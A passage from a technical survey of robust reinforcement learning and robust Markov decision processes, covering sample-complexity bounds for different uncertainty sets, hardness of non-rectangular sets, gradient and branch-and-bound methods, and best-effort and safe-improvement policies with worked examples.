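times. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 40 times for a return gap of 0.1 and about 4,000 for a gap of 0.01. If ε is 0.1, 40 is the minimum in both cases, because the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish actions whose difference it can tolerate. Now suppose an action is only 0.01 worse than its best alternative, but every route to it first loses 5. Its return gap is then at least 5, and the minimum falls below a single trial. An algorithm that only needs a good policy from the start can leave such actions unresolved.

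Tirinzoni and colleagues also give an elimination algorithm that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic terms and a factor of the number of steps squared. These results apply to the process that produces the data, so they don't show which actions are suboptimal after that process changes.

### Learning a robust policy from a simulator

For a neighbourhood with a fixed radius ρ but an unknown centre, the sample complexity is the total number of samples needed to find an ε-robust optimal policy. Most papers assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any given state and action. The program draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the simulator's transition probabilities, puts a set of radius ρ around the estimate and runs robust value iteration.

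A short argument gives a sufficient number for total variation sets. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each estimated distribution is within τ of the simulator's in total variation distance. As before, moving the centre of a set by τ changes a policy's worst-case return by at most γτ/(1 − γ)². The policy that is best for the estimated set may therefore look too good by this amount, while the truly best policy looks too bad by the same amount. The loss is at most

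ε = 2γτ/(1 − γ)²

Since τ is half the L1 distance, the earlier formula for the radius gives the number of samples needed. For the six pairs with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 111,000 per pair. With that many samples, each estimated robust action value is within 0.5 of the true one, so an action is robustly suboptimal if its estimate is more than 1 below the best estimate in its state.

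In this argument, the total grows as S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), leaving out logarithms. Panaganti and Kalathil proved a bound of the same order for total variation sets, in work from 2021 and 2022 that was among the first on this question. Their explicit formula is much looser and asks for about 26 million samples per pair in the example. They also covered sets based on two other measures of how far a distribution p is from the nominal p̂:

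- The chi-square divergence is the sum of (p(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′) over the next states.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)).

Panaganti and Kalathil's bound had an extra factor of ρ for chi-square sets and exp(1/(1 − γ))/ρ² for KL sets. The exponential is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. The KL bound also grew without limit as ρ approached zero, although the robust problem then becomes an ordinary one. An ordinary MDP needs only about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, with matching upper and lower bounds. Panaganti and Kalathil couldn't say whether the extra factors came from the robust problem or from their method of proof.

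### The current bounds

Much of the extra data that robust learning seemed to need was due to the proofs. For total variation sets, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found matching upper and lower bounds, and robustness never makes learning harder. For KL sets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give the best bounds in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. They credit the best chi-square bounds to Shi and colleagues.

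These bounds are all multiples of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the number of samples needed for an ordinary MDP, so they grow in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, SA, and to 1/ε². The multiples below omit constants and logarithms, and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

| Set | Enough samples, as a multiple | Necessary in the hardest problems, as a multiple |
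|---|---|---|
| Total variation | min{1, (1 − γ)/ρ} | The same |
| Chi-square | 1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1 − γ) | 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) |
| KL, ρ up to 1 | min{exp(2ρ/p_min), 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min} + √ρ/(1 − γ) | 1 for ρ below 1 − γ, then max{1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p_min} |
| KL, ρ from 1 to ln(1/p_min) | 1/p_min + e^ρ/(1 − γ) | max{1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p_min} |

With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.05, the formulas give these values:

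| ρ | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 to 11 | 1 to 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 to 33 | 11 to 45 |

At ρ = 0.1, a total variation set needs about a tenth of the samples of an ordinary MDP, while the other two need at least ten times as many. The bounds nearly agree for very small ρ, and because the constants are unknown, each entry is only a rough guide. For KL sets, the best earlier bound, from 2025, was 2,000 times the ordinary number at every radius. Wang and colleagues showed that most of the extra samples a small KL set seemed to need are unnecessary. Their results are purely theoretical, and they list simulations as future work.

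Total variation sets make learning easier because they shorten the effective horizon. At every step, nature can send the process to the worst state with probability ρ, whatever the current state is. A good state therefore loses its advantage quickly. If D is the difference between the highest and lowest robust values, then D is at most 1 from the current reward plus γ(1 − ρ)D from the future, so

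D ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γρ)

At γ = 0.99, D can be as high as 100 in an ordinary MDP, but at ρ = 0.1 it is at most about 9. Errors in the estimated probabilities affect the return only to the extent that the next states differ in value, so with a smaller D, fewer samples are needed to estimate the return equally accurately.

Chi-square and KL sets have a different effect, because they let nature multiply the probabilities of rare events, and errors in estimating those events grow with them. Suppose an action fails with a small nominal probability and ρ = 0.1:

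| Set | Worst-case failure probability if the nominal one is 1% | If it is 0.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 11% | 10.5% | 0.5 points |
| Chi-square | 4.1% | 2.7% | 1.4 points |
| KL | 8.1% | 6.2% | 1.9 points |

An estimation error of half a point stays the same size in the total variation set but becomes almost four times as large in the KL set. The same ρ also allows different amounts of change in different sets, so switching from a KL set to a total variation set to save samples, while keeping ρ at 0.1, gives a more pessimistic policy in this example.

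For KL sets, learning becomes easy again when ρ is large enough. Moving all the probability to a next state with nominal probability p̂(s′) produces a KL divergence of ln(1/p̂(s′)). Once ρ reaches ln(1/p_min), or about 3 for p_min = 0.05, nature can do this for any possible next state. The decision maker then has to plan for the worst possible outcome at every step, and needs to know only which outcomes are possible. Wang and colleagues show that about SA/p_min samples are necessary and sufficient, regardless of ε. In a problem with six state-action pairs and three next states each, 115 samples per pair reveal every possible transition with probability 0.95. However, few applications would want a policy that ignores how likely each outcome is.

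Total variation sets can make learning harder if the goal is the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed in this case, which match apart from logarithmic factors. The bounds depend on H₀, the largest difference between two states in total future reward relative to the average, under the nominal model. Moving a probability of ρ at each step changes the average reward by an amount on the order of ρH₀. Robustness adds a term to the bounds only if the target error ε is smaller than this amount. With ρ = 0.01 and H₀ = 20, the term appears when ε falls below about 0.2.

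In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) add a safety constraint, which requires a second total, such as a safety score, to stay above a limit in the worst case. They show that the program may then have to learn a policy that tracks how much of the limit remains, even if the set is rectangular by state-action pair.

In their example, the process first gives one unit of either reward or safety, each with a nominal probability of one half. The decision maker then chooses which of the two to collect next, and must end with at least one unit of safety. A policy that remembers the first outcome can pick whichever is missing and always end with one of each. If nature can shift the first probability by ρ/2, a policy without memory can guarantee a reward of at most 1 − ρ. Their algorithm adds the amount of safety still required to the state, much as a shield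 tracks its violation budget. For H steps, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/ε² simulator samples to come within ε of both the best reward and the safety limit.

### Learning without a simulator

A simulator lets the program sample any state directly. An agent that learns online has to reach a state before it can learn about it, and the worst-case model may lead to states that are rare in training. For instance, a robot that trains on dry floors collects no data about how to act on wet ones, but a total variation set can include models in which it ends up on a wet floor. Earlier papers on online learning avoided this problem by adding assumptions, such as a known failure state with zero reward.

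Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, instead use chi-square and KL sets, which never allow transitions that are impossible in the nominal model. Their agent acts in episodes of H steps. It keeps upper and lower estimates of the robust values, with a margin for states it has seldom visited, and tries the actions that look best under the upper estimates. The number of steps it needs grows as follows, without logarithms:

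| Set | Enough steps | Necessary in the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² | H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² |
| KL | H⁵ exp(2H²)SA/(p*_min ε²) | H⁵SA/(p*_min ε²) |

Here p*_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the robust optimal policy encounters in the nominal model. Ghosh and colleagues write that rarely visited states do not affect chi-square and KL sets, but both KL bounds grow as p*_min shrinks. The upper KL bound is also much too large to be practical, since exp(2H²) is about 5 × 10²¹ for five-step episodes. The earlier exponential factor for simulators turned out to be unnecessary, and this one may be too.

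The upper and lower bounds for chi-square sets match, but the lower bound cannot hold down to ρ = 0, where the problem is an ordinary MDP and the best online algorithms need only about H⁴SA/ε² steps. For radii where the lower bound holds, robustness multiplies the steps needed for online learning by about H(1 + ρ), or roughly 11 for ten-step episodes and ρ = 0.1.

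## Plausible sets with shared parameters or a few candidate models

A confidence region that limits the error at each state-action pair separately is rectangular. Many other plausible sets link states, for example because one unknown quantity affects them all. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of a patient's genetic background, which can influence how an illness develops at every stage. The set may also be a short list of complete models from different experts. Combining one expert's transitions for one state with another expert's transitions for a different state then produces a model that no expert proposed.

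Joint confidence regions also link states, because they limit the total error across them. A model in such a region can have a large error in one state only if its errors in the others are small. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that with enough data the smallest confidence regions are ellipsoids of this kind.

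The difference can be large. Suppose a model has 25 unknown parameters, estimated independently with equal standard errors, and a policy's return changes equally with each. At 95% confidence, the errors can add up to about 31 standard errors within the ellipsoid. They can add up to 153 within the smallest box around it, and to 77 within a box designed for 95% confidence from the start. But if the return depends on only one parameter, the box designed for 95% confidence is the better choice, since that parameter can be off by 3.1 standard errors within the box and 6.1 within the ellipsoid.

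### What a rectangular enlargement loses

Enlarging a linked set until it is rectangular keeps guarantees about returns valid but can make them lower than necessary, as with Left and Right earlier. Suppose a process pays 1 if two trials in a row have the same outcome, and both succeed with the same unknown probability p, between 0.2 and 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the expected payment is p² + (1 − p)², whose minimum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. The rectangular enlargement also allows the second trial to succeed with probability 0.2 after a success and 0.8 after a failure, which lowers the worst-case expected payment to 0.2.

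Checking only the extreme values of p instead overestimates the guaranteed payment. The expected payment is 0.68 at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, but it is lower at some values in between.

In the 2013 paper that derived a confidence region from an observed history, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem tested the effect of enlarging a linked set to a rectangular one. Their example was a machine with eight working conditions and two repair states. They computed repair policies from simulated observations and measured the policies' costs in the true model. Li and colleagues report that, compared with policies from an approximate method for the linked set, policies cost up to 30% more when the set was enlarged to be rectangular by state, and up to 60% more when it was enlarged to be rectangular by state-action pair.

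### Learning from the first outcome

When the true model stays fixed, a policy can learn about it while acting, as in the earlier example where either Left or Right always succeeds. In Grand-Clément's version, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other leads to a bad state with no reward, and the choice then repeats. The two candidate models differ in which action leads to the good state.

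Someone who knew the model would earn γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), which is 4.74 at γ = 0.9. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin every time and earns half as much, 2.37, in either model. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see where it leads, and choose correctly ever after. Its return in both models is

γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 4.29.

The robust value is 4.29. No policy can guarantee more, because the first choice succeeds half the time when averaged over the two models, whatever the policy does, and later choices can at best always succeed. The best stationary policy guarantees 1.92 less.

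| Plausible set and policies allowed | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Two models, policy may use memory | 4.29 |
| Two models, stationary policies only | 2.37 |
| Two models and all their averages | 2.37 |
| Rectangular by state-action pair | 0 |

Memory helps with the two-model set because the set is rectangular by state but not convex. Adding the averages of the two models removes this benefit. In the last row, both actions can lead to the bad state under the same model.

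Learning works poorly if the model can change during use. If nature could choose between the two models in every round, the fair coin would still guarantee 2.37. The learning policy could be right only in the first round, so it would guarantee just 0.45.

A single mistake matters less when the process runs for longer. At γ = 0.99, the learning policy loses 1% of the return available to someone who knows the model, compared with almost 10% at γ = 0.9. Wang and Si study the limiting case, in which only the long-run average reward counts. There, a learning algorithm is robust optimal if its total shortfall from the optimal average grows more slowly than the number of steps, uniformly over the plausible set. This is true even if the set links states in complicated ways. When such an algorithm exists, the robust value is the lowest of the models' optimal averages.

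The result requires early mistakes to be recoverable. Wang and Si assume roughly that, in every plausible model, some policy can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. They also construct a case without such a condition in which every policy's shortfall grows in proportion to time. A long-run average also reflects little of what happens in the first thousand steps, and the shortfall of a typical learning algorithm grows with the square root of the number of steps.

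They therefore combine learning with a statistical test. Their policy starts each stage by following the best policy for the worst-case model, while checking whether the observed transitions fit that model. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. Later stages are longer, and the test raises fewer false alarms in them. This policy is still robust optimal, and its expected total reward is never more than a fixed amount below the robust average reward times the number of steps so far.

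### When the best policy depends on the start

A simplified version of Grand-Clément's example shows why some linked sets have no policy that is robust optimal from every starting distribution. It has two states, A and B, which share an unknown parameter p from 0 to 1, and only the first reward counts. State A gives an expected reward of 1 − p. In state B, Pass gives 0 and Bet gives 2p − 1 on average.

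From B, the robust optimal choice is Pass, because Bet loses 1 if p is zero. Now suppose the process starts in A or B with equal probability. Always passing guarantees nothing, since p could be 1. Betting half the time in B gives

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. Bet works as insurance here, because it pays when the reward in A is low. But from B alone the same policy could lose 0.5.

The conflict arises only when the starting state is random. Grand-Clément notes that, for fixed starting states, one can combine the best policies for each into a single policy with memory of the starting state. A guarantee for linked sets should therefore include the starting distribution as well as ε.

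### How hard it is to evaluate one policy

Even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Deciding whether a network has such a cycle is NP-hard.

In one example, a process moves between n towns along one-way roads. It starts in its home town and collects a reward of 1 whenever it is there. There are no decisions to make. The plausible set contains all transition probabilities along the roads for which the probabilities of entering each town also add up to 1. This condition links the towns, because a higher probability of entering a town from one of them means a lower total probability of entering it from the others.

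Under this condition, the process spends equal time in all the towns it keeps visiting, so it comes home after at most n steps on average. With discounting, visits home at irregular intervals are worth more than visits at regular intervals with the same average. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), about 1.54 for ten towns at γ = 0.9, and a model reaches this minimum only if the process always comes home after exactly n steps. Such a model exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, so any algorithm that computes the worst-case return also determines whether the network has one.

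### Finding a good policy for a list of models

A finite list of models removes this difficulty, because one can evaluate a stationary policy in each model and take the lowest return. Finding a good policy is still hard. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that finding an ε-optimal stationary policy for a finite list is NP-hard for any fixed γ and any

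ε < 0.5γ³/(1 − γ).

The costs to be minimised are between 0 and 1 per step, so the total discounted cost is at most 10 at γ = 0.9 and at most 100 at γ = 0.99. The limit is about 3.6 in the first case and about 48.5 in the second. The general problem therefore remains hard even if a rough answer is acceptable.

The proof translates 3-SAT, as Lutz and colleagues did for regret, but it also covers randomised policies:

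1. Each clause of the formula becomes a model. That model sends the process from the start to a state for its clause.
2. There, the policy picks one of the three variables in the clause and moves to that variable's state.
3. In the variable's state, the policy chooses true or false. If the choice satisfies the clause, there is no further cost. Otherwise, the process costs 1 per step forever.

If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, a policy that follows it has a worst-case cost of zero. If none does, any stationary policy can still be turned into an assignment by rounding its choice for each variable to the more likely value. This assignment violates some clause, so the policy makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half at each of that clause's variables. Its cost in the model for that clause is at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). An ε-optimal policy with ε below this amount would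 therefore be enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

This proof works only for stationary policies. A policy with memory could remember the clause state, which identifies the true model, and set each variable to satisfy that clause alone, so its cost would be zero for every formula. The theorem leaves open whether near-optimal policies with memory are also hard to find.

Kitamura and colleagues prove a similar result for plausible sets whose transitions are rectangular by state-action pair but whose costs come from a finite list. For these sets, the problem is hard when ε is below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), which is about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. It is therefore also NP-hard to decide whether some stationary policy meets several safety limits at once, each in its own worst case.

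### What gradient methods can and cannot do

The hardness result contradicts earlier claims about gradient methods. These methods find a worst model for the current policy, shift the action probabilities slightly to reduce the cost in that model, and repeat. They don't require rectangularity, only a way to find the worst model. In 2023, Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that such a method finds an ε-optimal policy in polynomially many steps for any compact plausible set. Kitamura and different coauthors published a similar result in 2025.

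Both results relied on subgradient dominance, a property that rules out policies that no small change can improve but that are still far from optimal. Kitamura and colleagues show that the property can fail with only two models. Their example has two rooms and a state that costs 1 each time the process leaves it. In the first model, room 1 is dangerous:

| Place | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
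| Room 1 | Stay | Go to the costly state |
| Room 2 | Go to room 1 | Stay |
| Costly state | Go to room 2 | Go to room 2 |

The second model swaps the rooms. The process starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1. If the policy always takes the first action, the process ends up in the dangerous room but stays there safely, so the cost is 0.1. Always taking the second action costs 0.505 at γ = 0.9, because the process also visits the costly state whenever it starts in the dangerous room.

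The second policy is much worse, yet no small change improves it. Taking the first action slightly more often in room 1 helps if that room is dangerous, since it delays the cost. But if room 2 is dangerous, the same change sends the process there, and the policy's usual action then leads to the costly state, so the worst-case cost rises. A gradient method that starts from this policy and takes small steps stays close to it.

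The 2025 proof mistakenly treats an average of the two models' gradients as the gradient of a single model. For each model alone, there is a direction that reduces its cost, but the average can fail to give one. Li and colleagues rely on the same step in their method for finding a near-optimal policy, so the method's guarantee lacks a valid proof. Their results on evaluating a given policy do not depend on this step.

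Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient dominance does hold under either of two conditions, provided that the process can start in every state:

- For each policy, all the worst-case models have the same transition probabilities. This is true when only the costs are uncertain.
- For each policy, a single worst-case model gives the highest cost for every action in every state. This is true for sets that are rectangular by state-action pair.

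The second condition also covers some sets with shared parameters. In these sets, called r-rectangular, each transition distribution is a known mixture of r unknown distributions that can vary independently. A few hidden factors can then affect every state, but dynamic programming still finds an ε-optimal policy in polynomial time.

We don't yet know whether gradient methods always succeed for sets that are rectangular only by state, although Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that they do. The proven bound on the number of steps is also far too large to be of direct use. It grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, and the second factor alone is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9.

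### Branch and bound for candidate models

For a short list of models and a small enough problem, branch and bound can find the best deterministic stationary policy and prove that it is the best:

1. Solve each model as an ordinary MDP. The lowest of the optimal returns is an upper bound on every policy's worst-case return.
2. Evaluate a few policies in all the models and keep the one with the best worst case.
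3. Pick a state and split the problem into branches, one for each action there. Repeat the first two steps in each branch, with that action fixed.
4. Discard any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the best worst case so far, and keep splitting the others.

In the two-room example, the bounds are lower bounds on cost. If a policy takes the second action in room 1 and room 1 is dangerous, the cost is at least 0.505, whatever the policy does in room 2. Always taking the first action has a cost of only 0.1, so the program discards the branch with the second action in room 1. The same argument applies to room 2, so the only policy left is the one that always takes the first action, which the gradient method missed.

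The number of branches can grow exponentially, as expected from the hardness result, but the program can stop at any time and still give a valid ε for the best policy found so far. This ε is the highest remaining upper bound minus that policy's worst-case value, and it applies only among deterministic stationary policies. Comparing the policy with randomised policies or policies with memory requires the bound from step 1 for the whole problem, before any splitting.

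### Bounds for shared parameters

When a parameter can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many models to check. Li and colleagues offer two ways to search for the worst one for a given policy. The first follows the gradient but adds random noise, so that the search can move past a model that is worse than similar models but not the worst overall. With enough steps, its expected result is within any chosen error of the worst case, but the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

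The second search has no noise and may stop at a model that is not the worst. It takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², and its error is at most

C(2ε + D).

Here C is the largest factor by which the discounted time spent in any state can differ between models in the enlarged set, which is rectangular by state. D measures how far the original set is from rectangular. It is the increase in the policy's worst-case loss when the set is enlarged, estimated from the gradient at the least favourable model in the original set. D is zero if the original set is already rectangular by state. The bound also requires that the policy can reach every state from every other in all models of the enlarged set.

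On a 5 × 5 grid, the two searches agreed when the set was rectangular. For small linked sets, the noisy search found models with higher costs and took about 310 to 430 seconds, compared with 500 to 1,950 for the other search. On some 2 × 2 grids, the costs it found were up to 80% higher. For the machine-repair problem, Li and colleagues combined the noisy search with gradient steps on the policy. With five unknown parameters, the resulting policy's true cost was within 0.5% of the earlier approximate method's, and both were close to the optimum of 5.98, though this test does not guarantee good performance on every problem.

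A search of this kind can only underestimate how bad the worst case is, because its result comes from one model in the set, which may not be the worst. Since the rectangular enlargement can only overestimate it, the true worst case lies between the two results. Splitting the parameter's range into pieces and enlarging each piece separately can narrow the gap.

For the process with two equal trials, the enlargement of the whole range of p guarantees 0.2. Splitting the range in half at p = 0.5 raises the guarantee to 0.35. Four equal pieces give 0.425 and 30 give 0.49, close to the true worst case of 0.5. However, the number of combinations of pieces multiplies with each added parameter. If each of five parameters needed 30 pieces, there would be about 24 million combinations, and the version of the machine problem with 25 parameters would be far too large to solve this way.

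### Conclusions about single actions

For a finite list, one can easily check whether an action is suboptimal in every plausible model by solving each model as an ordinary MDP and computing the action's loss. With shared parameters, splitting the parameter range into pieces and testing each one separately strengthens the optimistic-value test. In the earlier example with rewards of p and p − 0.1, where p is between 0.4 and 0.8, the test failed on the whole range. With five equal pieces, p varies by only 0.08 within each, so the first action's lowest reward in each piece exceeds the second's highest. The second action is therefore suboptimal in every model. Different alternatives may rule out an action in different pieces.

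The robust action gap is harder to replace, because it compares actions by their separate worst cases. Bet has a worst case of −1 in state B and Pass has 0, yet the robust optimal policy for a random start bets half the time. But the earlier limit on a policy's discounted gaps in the worst-case model P_low has a counterpart in every plausible model. Let Δ_P(s, a) be the loss from taking action a in state s when P is the true model, and V_P the optimal return from the start. For every P in the plausible set and every ε-robust optimal policy,

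E[ Δ_P(s₀, a₀) + γΔ_P(s₁, a₁) + γ²Δ_P(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ V_P − V_rob + ε

where E averages over runs of the policy in P. The left-hand side is the policy's regret in P, and the policy's return there is at least V_rob − ε. The argument uses no rectangularity, and it also holds for policies with memory. If V_rob is unknown, any policy's worst-case return can take its place, at the price of a looser limit.

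In Grand-Clément's example with two models, V_P − V_rob is 4.74 − 4.29 = 0.45 and each wrong choice loses 0.9. With ε = 0, the expected discounted number of wrong choices is therefore at most one half in each model. The first choice is wrong with probability x in one model and 1 − x in the other, so x must be one half, which already reaches the limit in both models. Every robust optimal policy must make its first choice by a fair coin toss and make no wrong choices afterwards.

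The limit is this tight only because V_P is close to V_rob in both models. In the one-shot guessing game, the optimal return is 1 in each model and the robust value is 0.5, so the limit allows an expected loss of 0.5. With that much loss allowed, it can't rule out either guess or even Pass, although no robust optimal policy passes.

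## When worst-case choice is too cautious

Nature is rarely an opponent, but ranking policies by their worst case treats it as one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind, where the wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy. Worst-case choice can then discard a good policy for a tiny gain in the worst case. Suppose Safe yielded 3.65 instead of 5. It would still be the only robust optimal choice, because Risky's worst case is 3.6, but Risky is better whenever p is above about 0.41 and yields 7.2 at p = 0.8. If Safe yielded exactly 3.6, the two would tie in the worst case, although Risky would be at least as good in every model.

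Xu and Mannor argued in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) that the policy with the best worst case may be mediocre in every model. They also noted that the chosen policy depends heavily on the exact set of plausible models, which analysts often pick by an ad hoc rule. With Safe at 3.65, raising the lower limit on p from 0.40 to 0.41 makes Risky robust optimal.

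### Breaking ties with dominance

One policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high in every plausible model and higher in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* recommends choosing a policy that is both robust optimal and best-effort, and proves that one always exists when the set of plausible models is rectangular by state.

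When the list of models is finite, Grand-Clément finds a robust optimal policy that no other policy strictly dominates by choosing, among the robust optimal policies, one with the highest sum of returns over all the models. Any policy that strictly dominated it would have at least as good a worst case, so it would also be robust optimal. It would also have a higher sum, which contradicts the choice of a robust optimal policy with the highest sum.

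The example with ξ and 2ξ from the section on actions that are suboptimal in every plausible model shows how much a tie can hide. Two actions in the first state give no reward and lead to a second state with probabilities ξ and 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. The second state gives a reward of 1 per step and returns to the first with probability one half. Suppose the policy takes the first action with probability x, so that it moves to the second state with probability q = ξ(2 − x) at each step. At γ = 0.9, solving the two value equations gives a return from the first state of

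180q / (11 + 18q).

| Policy in the first state | Return if ξ = 0 | Return if ξ = 0.1 | Return if ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0 | 1.41 | 4.50 |
| Fair coin toss | 0 | 1.97 | 5.51 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 2.47 | 6.21 |

Every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so all of them are robust optimal. The return increases with q, and q is largest when x = 0, so always taking the second action strictly dominates every other policy. The paper's figure caption labels the first action as the best-effort one, but the paper's equations and text match the table.

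The paper's algorithm narrows down the candidates in three stages and stops as soon as only one policy is left:

1. Find the robust optimal policies with robust value iteration.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest best-case return.
3. Compare how fast the remaining policies' returns rise as the model moves from the worst case to the best, one state at a time. Keep those that rise fastest at the worst case and, if there is still a tie, those that rise slowest at the best case. A slower rise there means a higher return just before it.

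In the example, the second stage already picks the right policy, because 6.21 is the highest best-case return.

The experiments used grid worlds in which every move came in two versions, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one with at most that chance. The two versions have the same worst case, but the second is never worse. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the better version in 21% to 90% of states, depending mostly on which version came first in the input file. Adding the second stage raised this to 100%. It almost doubled the running time for 100 states, from about 2 to 4 seconds, but added only about 11% for 10,000 states. In a separate test with sets that were rectangular only by state, the second stage added about 68% to the running time for 900 states, while using the third stage instead added about 5%. The third stage's running time can grow as AS⁴ for A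 actions and S states, so it may become slow in larger problems.

Dominance can only break ties between robust optimal policies. In the original three-action process, Safe is the only such policy, so it is also best-effort, even though Risky earns more whenever p is above 5/9.

### Dominance among near-optimal policies

Exact ties are rare when the numbers come from data, and a program that computes approximate values can't distinguish them from near-ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* leaves ε-robust optimal policies to future work, but some of their properties follow directly from the definitions.

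A policy that dominates an ε-robust optimal policy is also ε-robust optimal, since its worst case is at least as good. A decision maker can therefore replace any ε-robust optimal policy with one that dominates it without weakening the guarantee. A dominating policy often exists. For ε = 0.5, for example, an ε-robust optimal policy may play Poor 12% of the time and Safe otherwise, which earns between 0.28 and 0.49 less than always playing Safe, depending on the model. However, no policy can beat an ε-robust optimal one by more than ε in every model, because its worst-case return would then exceed the robust value.

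The three-stage algorithm doesn't carry over directly. If the set is rectangular by state-action pair, a policy can combine exactly tied actions freely, but the losses from nearly tied actions add up. One solution is to keep only actions whose robust gap is at most (1 − γ)ε, as for lists of permitted actions, and then choose the policy with the highest best-case value among those that use only these actions. With Safe at 3.65, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.05. Risky just meets it and is chosen for its best-case value of 7.2. In larger problems, a policy that uses some of the excluded actions may still dominate the chosen policy.

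### Trading the guarantee for nominal return

The best case is no more typical than the worst. A decision maker who trusts the nominal model P̂ may prefer to use that instead. Xu and Mannor maximise a weighted sum,

λR(π, P̂) + (1 − λ)R_min(π),

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. The solutions form a curve, on which a higher nominal return always means a lower worst-case return. The decision maker can look at the whole curve before choosing a point, so nobody has to guess a weight in advance. Each point is also the ε-robust optimal policy with the highest nominal return for some ε.

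In the three-action process with a nominal p of 0.6, playing Risky with probability x and Safe otherwise has a nominal return of 5 + 0.4x and a worst-case return of 5 − 1.4x. Each 0.1 gained in nominal return lowers the guarantee by 0.35. The weighted sum, with weight λ on the nominal return, favours Safe for λ below 7/9 and Risky above it. Allowing the guarantee to fall by ε = 0.5 raises the best nominal return only to about 5.14, a poor exchange for most people. In the version with Safe at 3.65, switching from Safe to Risky lowers the guarantee by 0.05 and raises the nominal return by 1.75.

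Xu and Mannor's method can compute the whole curve when only the rewards are uncertain and their plausible set is rectangular by state. It describes a policy by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The nominal return is linear in these numbers, and the worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions, which duality turns into part of a linear program. As λ increases from 0 to 1, the solution stays at one corner of the feasible region for a while, then moves to a neighbouring corner, and the method follows each move. The number of moves can be exponential in theory, but the method works well in practice.

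One example is a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it ages, with uncertain running costs. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost had costs of 18.76 and 25.68. Choosing the second policy over the first raised the nominal cost by about 12% and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12%, and many other policies fell between the two. In simulations where the nominal costs were right on average, policies chosen mainly for their nominal cost had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on measures that gave extra weight to very expensive runs.

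Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem harder, because the best compromise may need memory. In Xu and Mannor's example, a process goes left or right with equal probability. After going right, it always reaches a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst one. After going left, it earns 10 in the nominal model and reaches the same choice only in the worst model. If the two models are weighted equally, the gamble is better after going right, since 8 + 4 exceeds 5 + 5. After going left, the choice matters only in the worst model, where the certain 5 is better. The expected returns in the two models add up to 13.5 for a policy that remembers the route, but at most 13 for one without memory. The best policy can depend on the whole history, which may make it intractable to compute.

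### Improving on a policy already in use

A hospital or company usually has a policy already, and may want to replace it only if the new one is sure to be at least as good. Robust optimality doesn't ensure this. If the current policy is always Risky, switching to Safe loses 2.2 when p = 0.8. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the current policy, or baseline, π_B:

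max over π of min over P in U of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ]

Keeping the baseline gives an improvement of zero, so the solution does at least as well as the baseline in every plausible model. Minimax regret instead compares a policy with the best policy for each model.

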